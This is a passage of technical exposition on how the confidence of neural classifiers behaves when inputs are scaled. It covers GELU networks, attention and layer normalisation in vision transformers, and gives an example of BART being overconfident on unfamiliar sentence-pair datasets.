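Unlike a ReLU network, a modern transformer contains attention layers, normalises its features, and usually has smooth units. Of these differences, only the normalisation prevents confidence from going to one.

Replacing every ReLU in a network with a GELU, which is smooth, doesn't change the limit. The two functions never differ by more than about 0.17, so the first layer's outputs change by at most that much. Each later layer multiplies this difference by fixed weights and adds at most another 0.17, so the difference in the logits stays below a fixed bound for all inputs. If the gap between two logits of the ReLU network grows without limit along δx, so does the gap in the GELU network, and the GELU network's confidence also tends to one. This answers, for networks made of linear layers and GELUs, the question that Ulmer and Cinà left open.

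The proof of the theorem doesn't cover attention layers, because they are not piecewise affine. An attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors, one for each part of the input, and the weights depend on products of features. Without normalisation or offsets, multiplying the input by δ multiplies these products by δ². As δ grows, almost all the weight goes to the part with the largest product, and the layer outputs that part's vector, which grows like δ, so the logits would generally still grow linearly.

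Layer normalisation stops the logits from growing without limit as the pixel values are scaled up. A typical vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each one into a vector and normalises the vectors before every attention layer and every block of hidden units. It classifies the image from an additional vector that starts with the same value for every image. As the pixel values grow, the normalised patch vectors approach fixed values, and so does everything the additional vector receives from them. The logits therefore converge, and the confidence approaches a value below one.

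As in other networks with layer normalisation, the limit can still be extremely close to one. It also depends on the image, because normalisation removes only the size of each patch and keeps its direction.

The limit hardly applies to language models, because tokens can't be scaled, but these models can still be overconfident on unfamiliar text. Li and colleagues took BART, a transformer trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on two other collections of sentence pairs, SNLI and QNLI. The threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted more than 95% of SNLI and more than 92% of QNLI, about as many as random scores would. High confidence on SNLI may be justified, because it poses the same task with the same three labels. QNLI, however, asks whether a sentence answers a question, which BART had not learned to judge.
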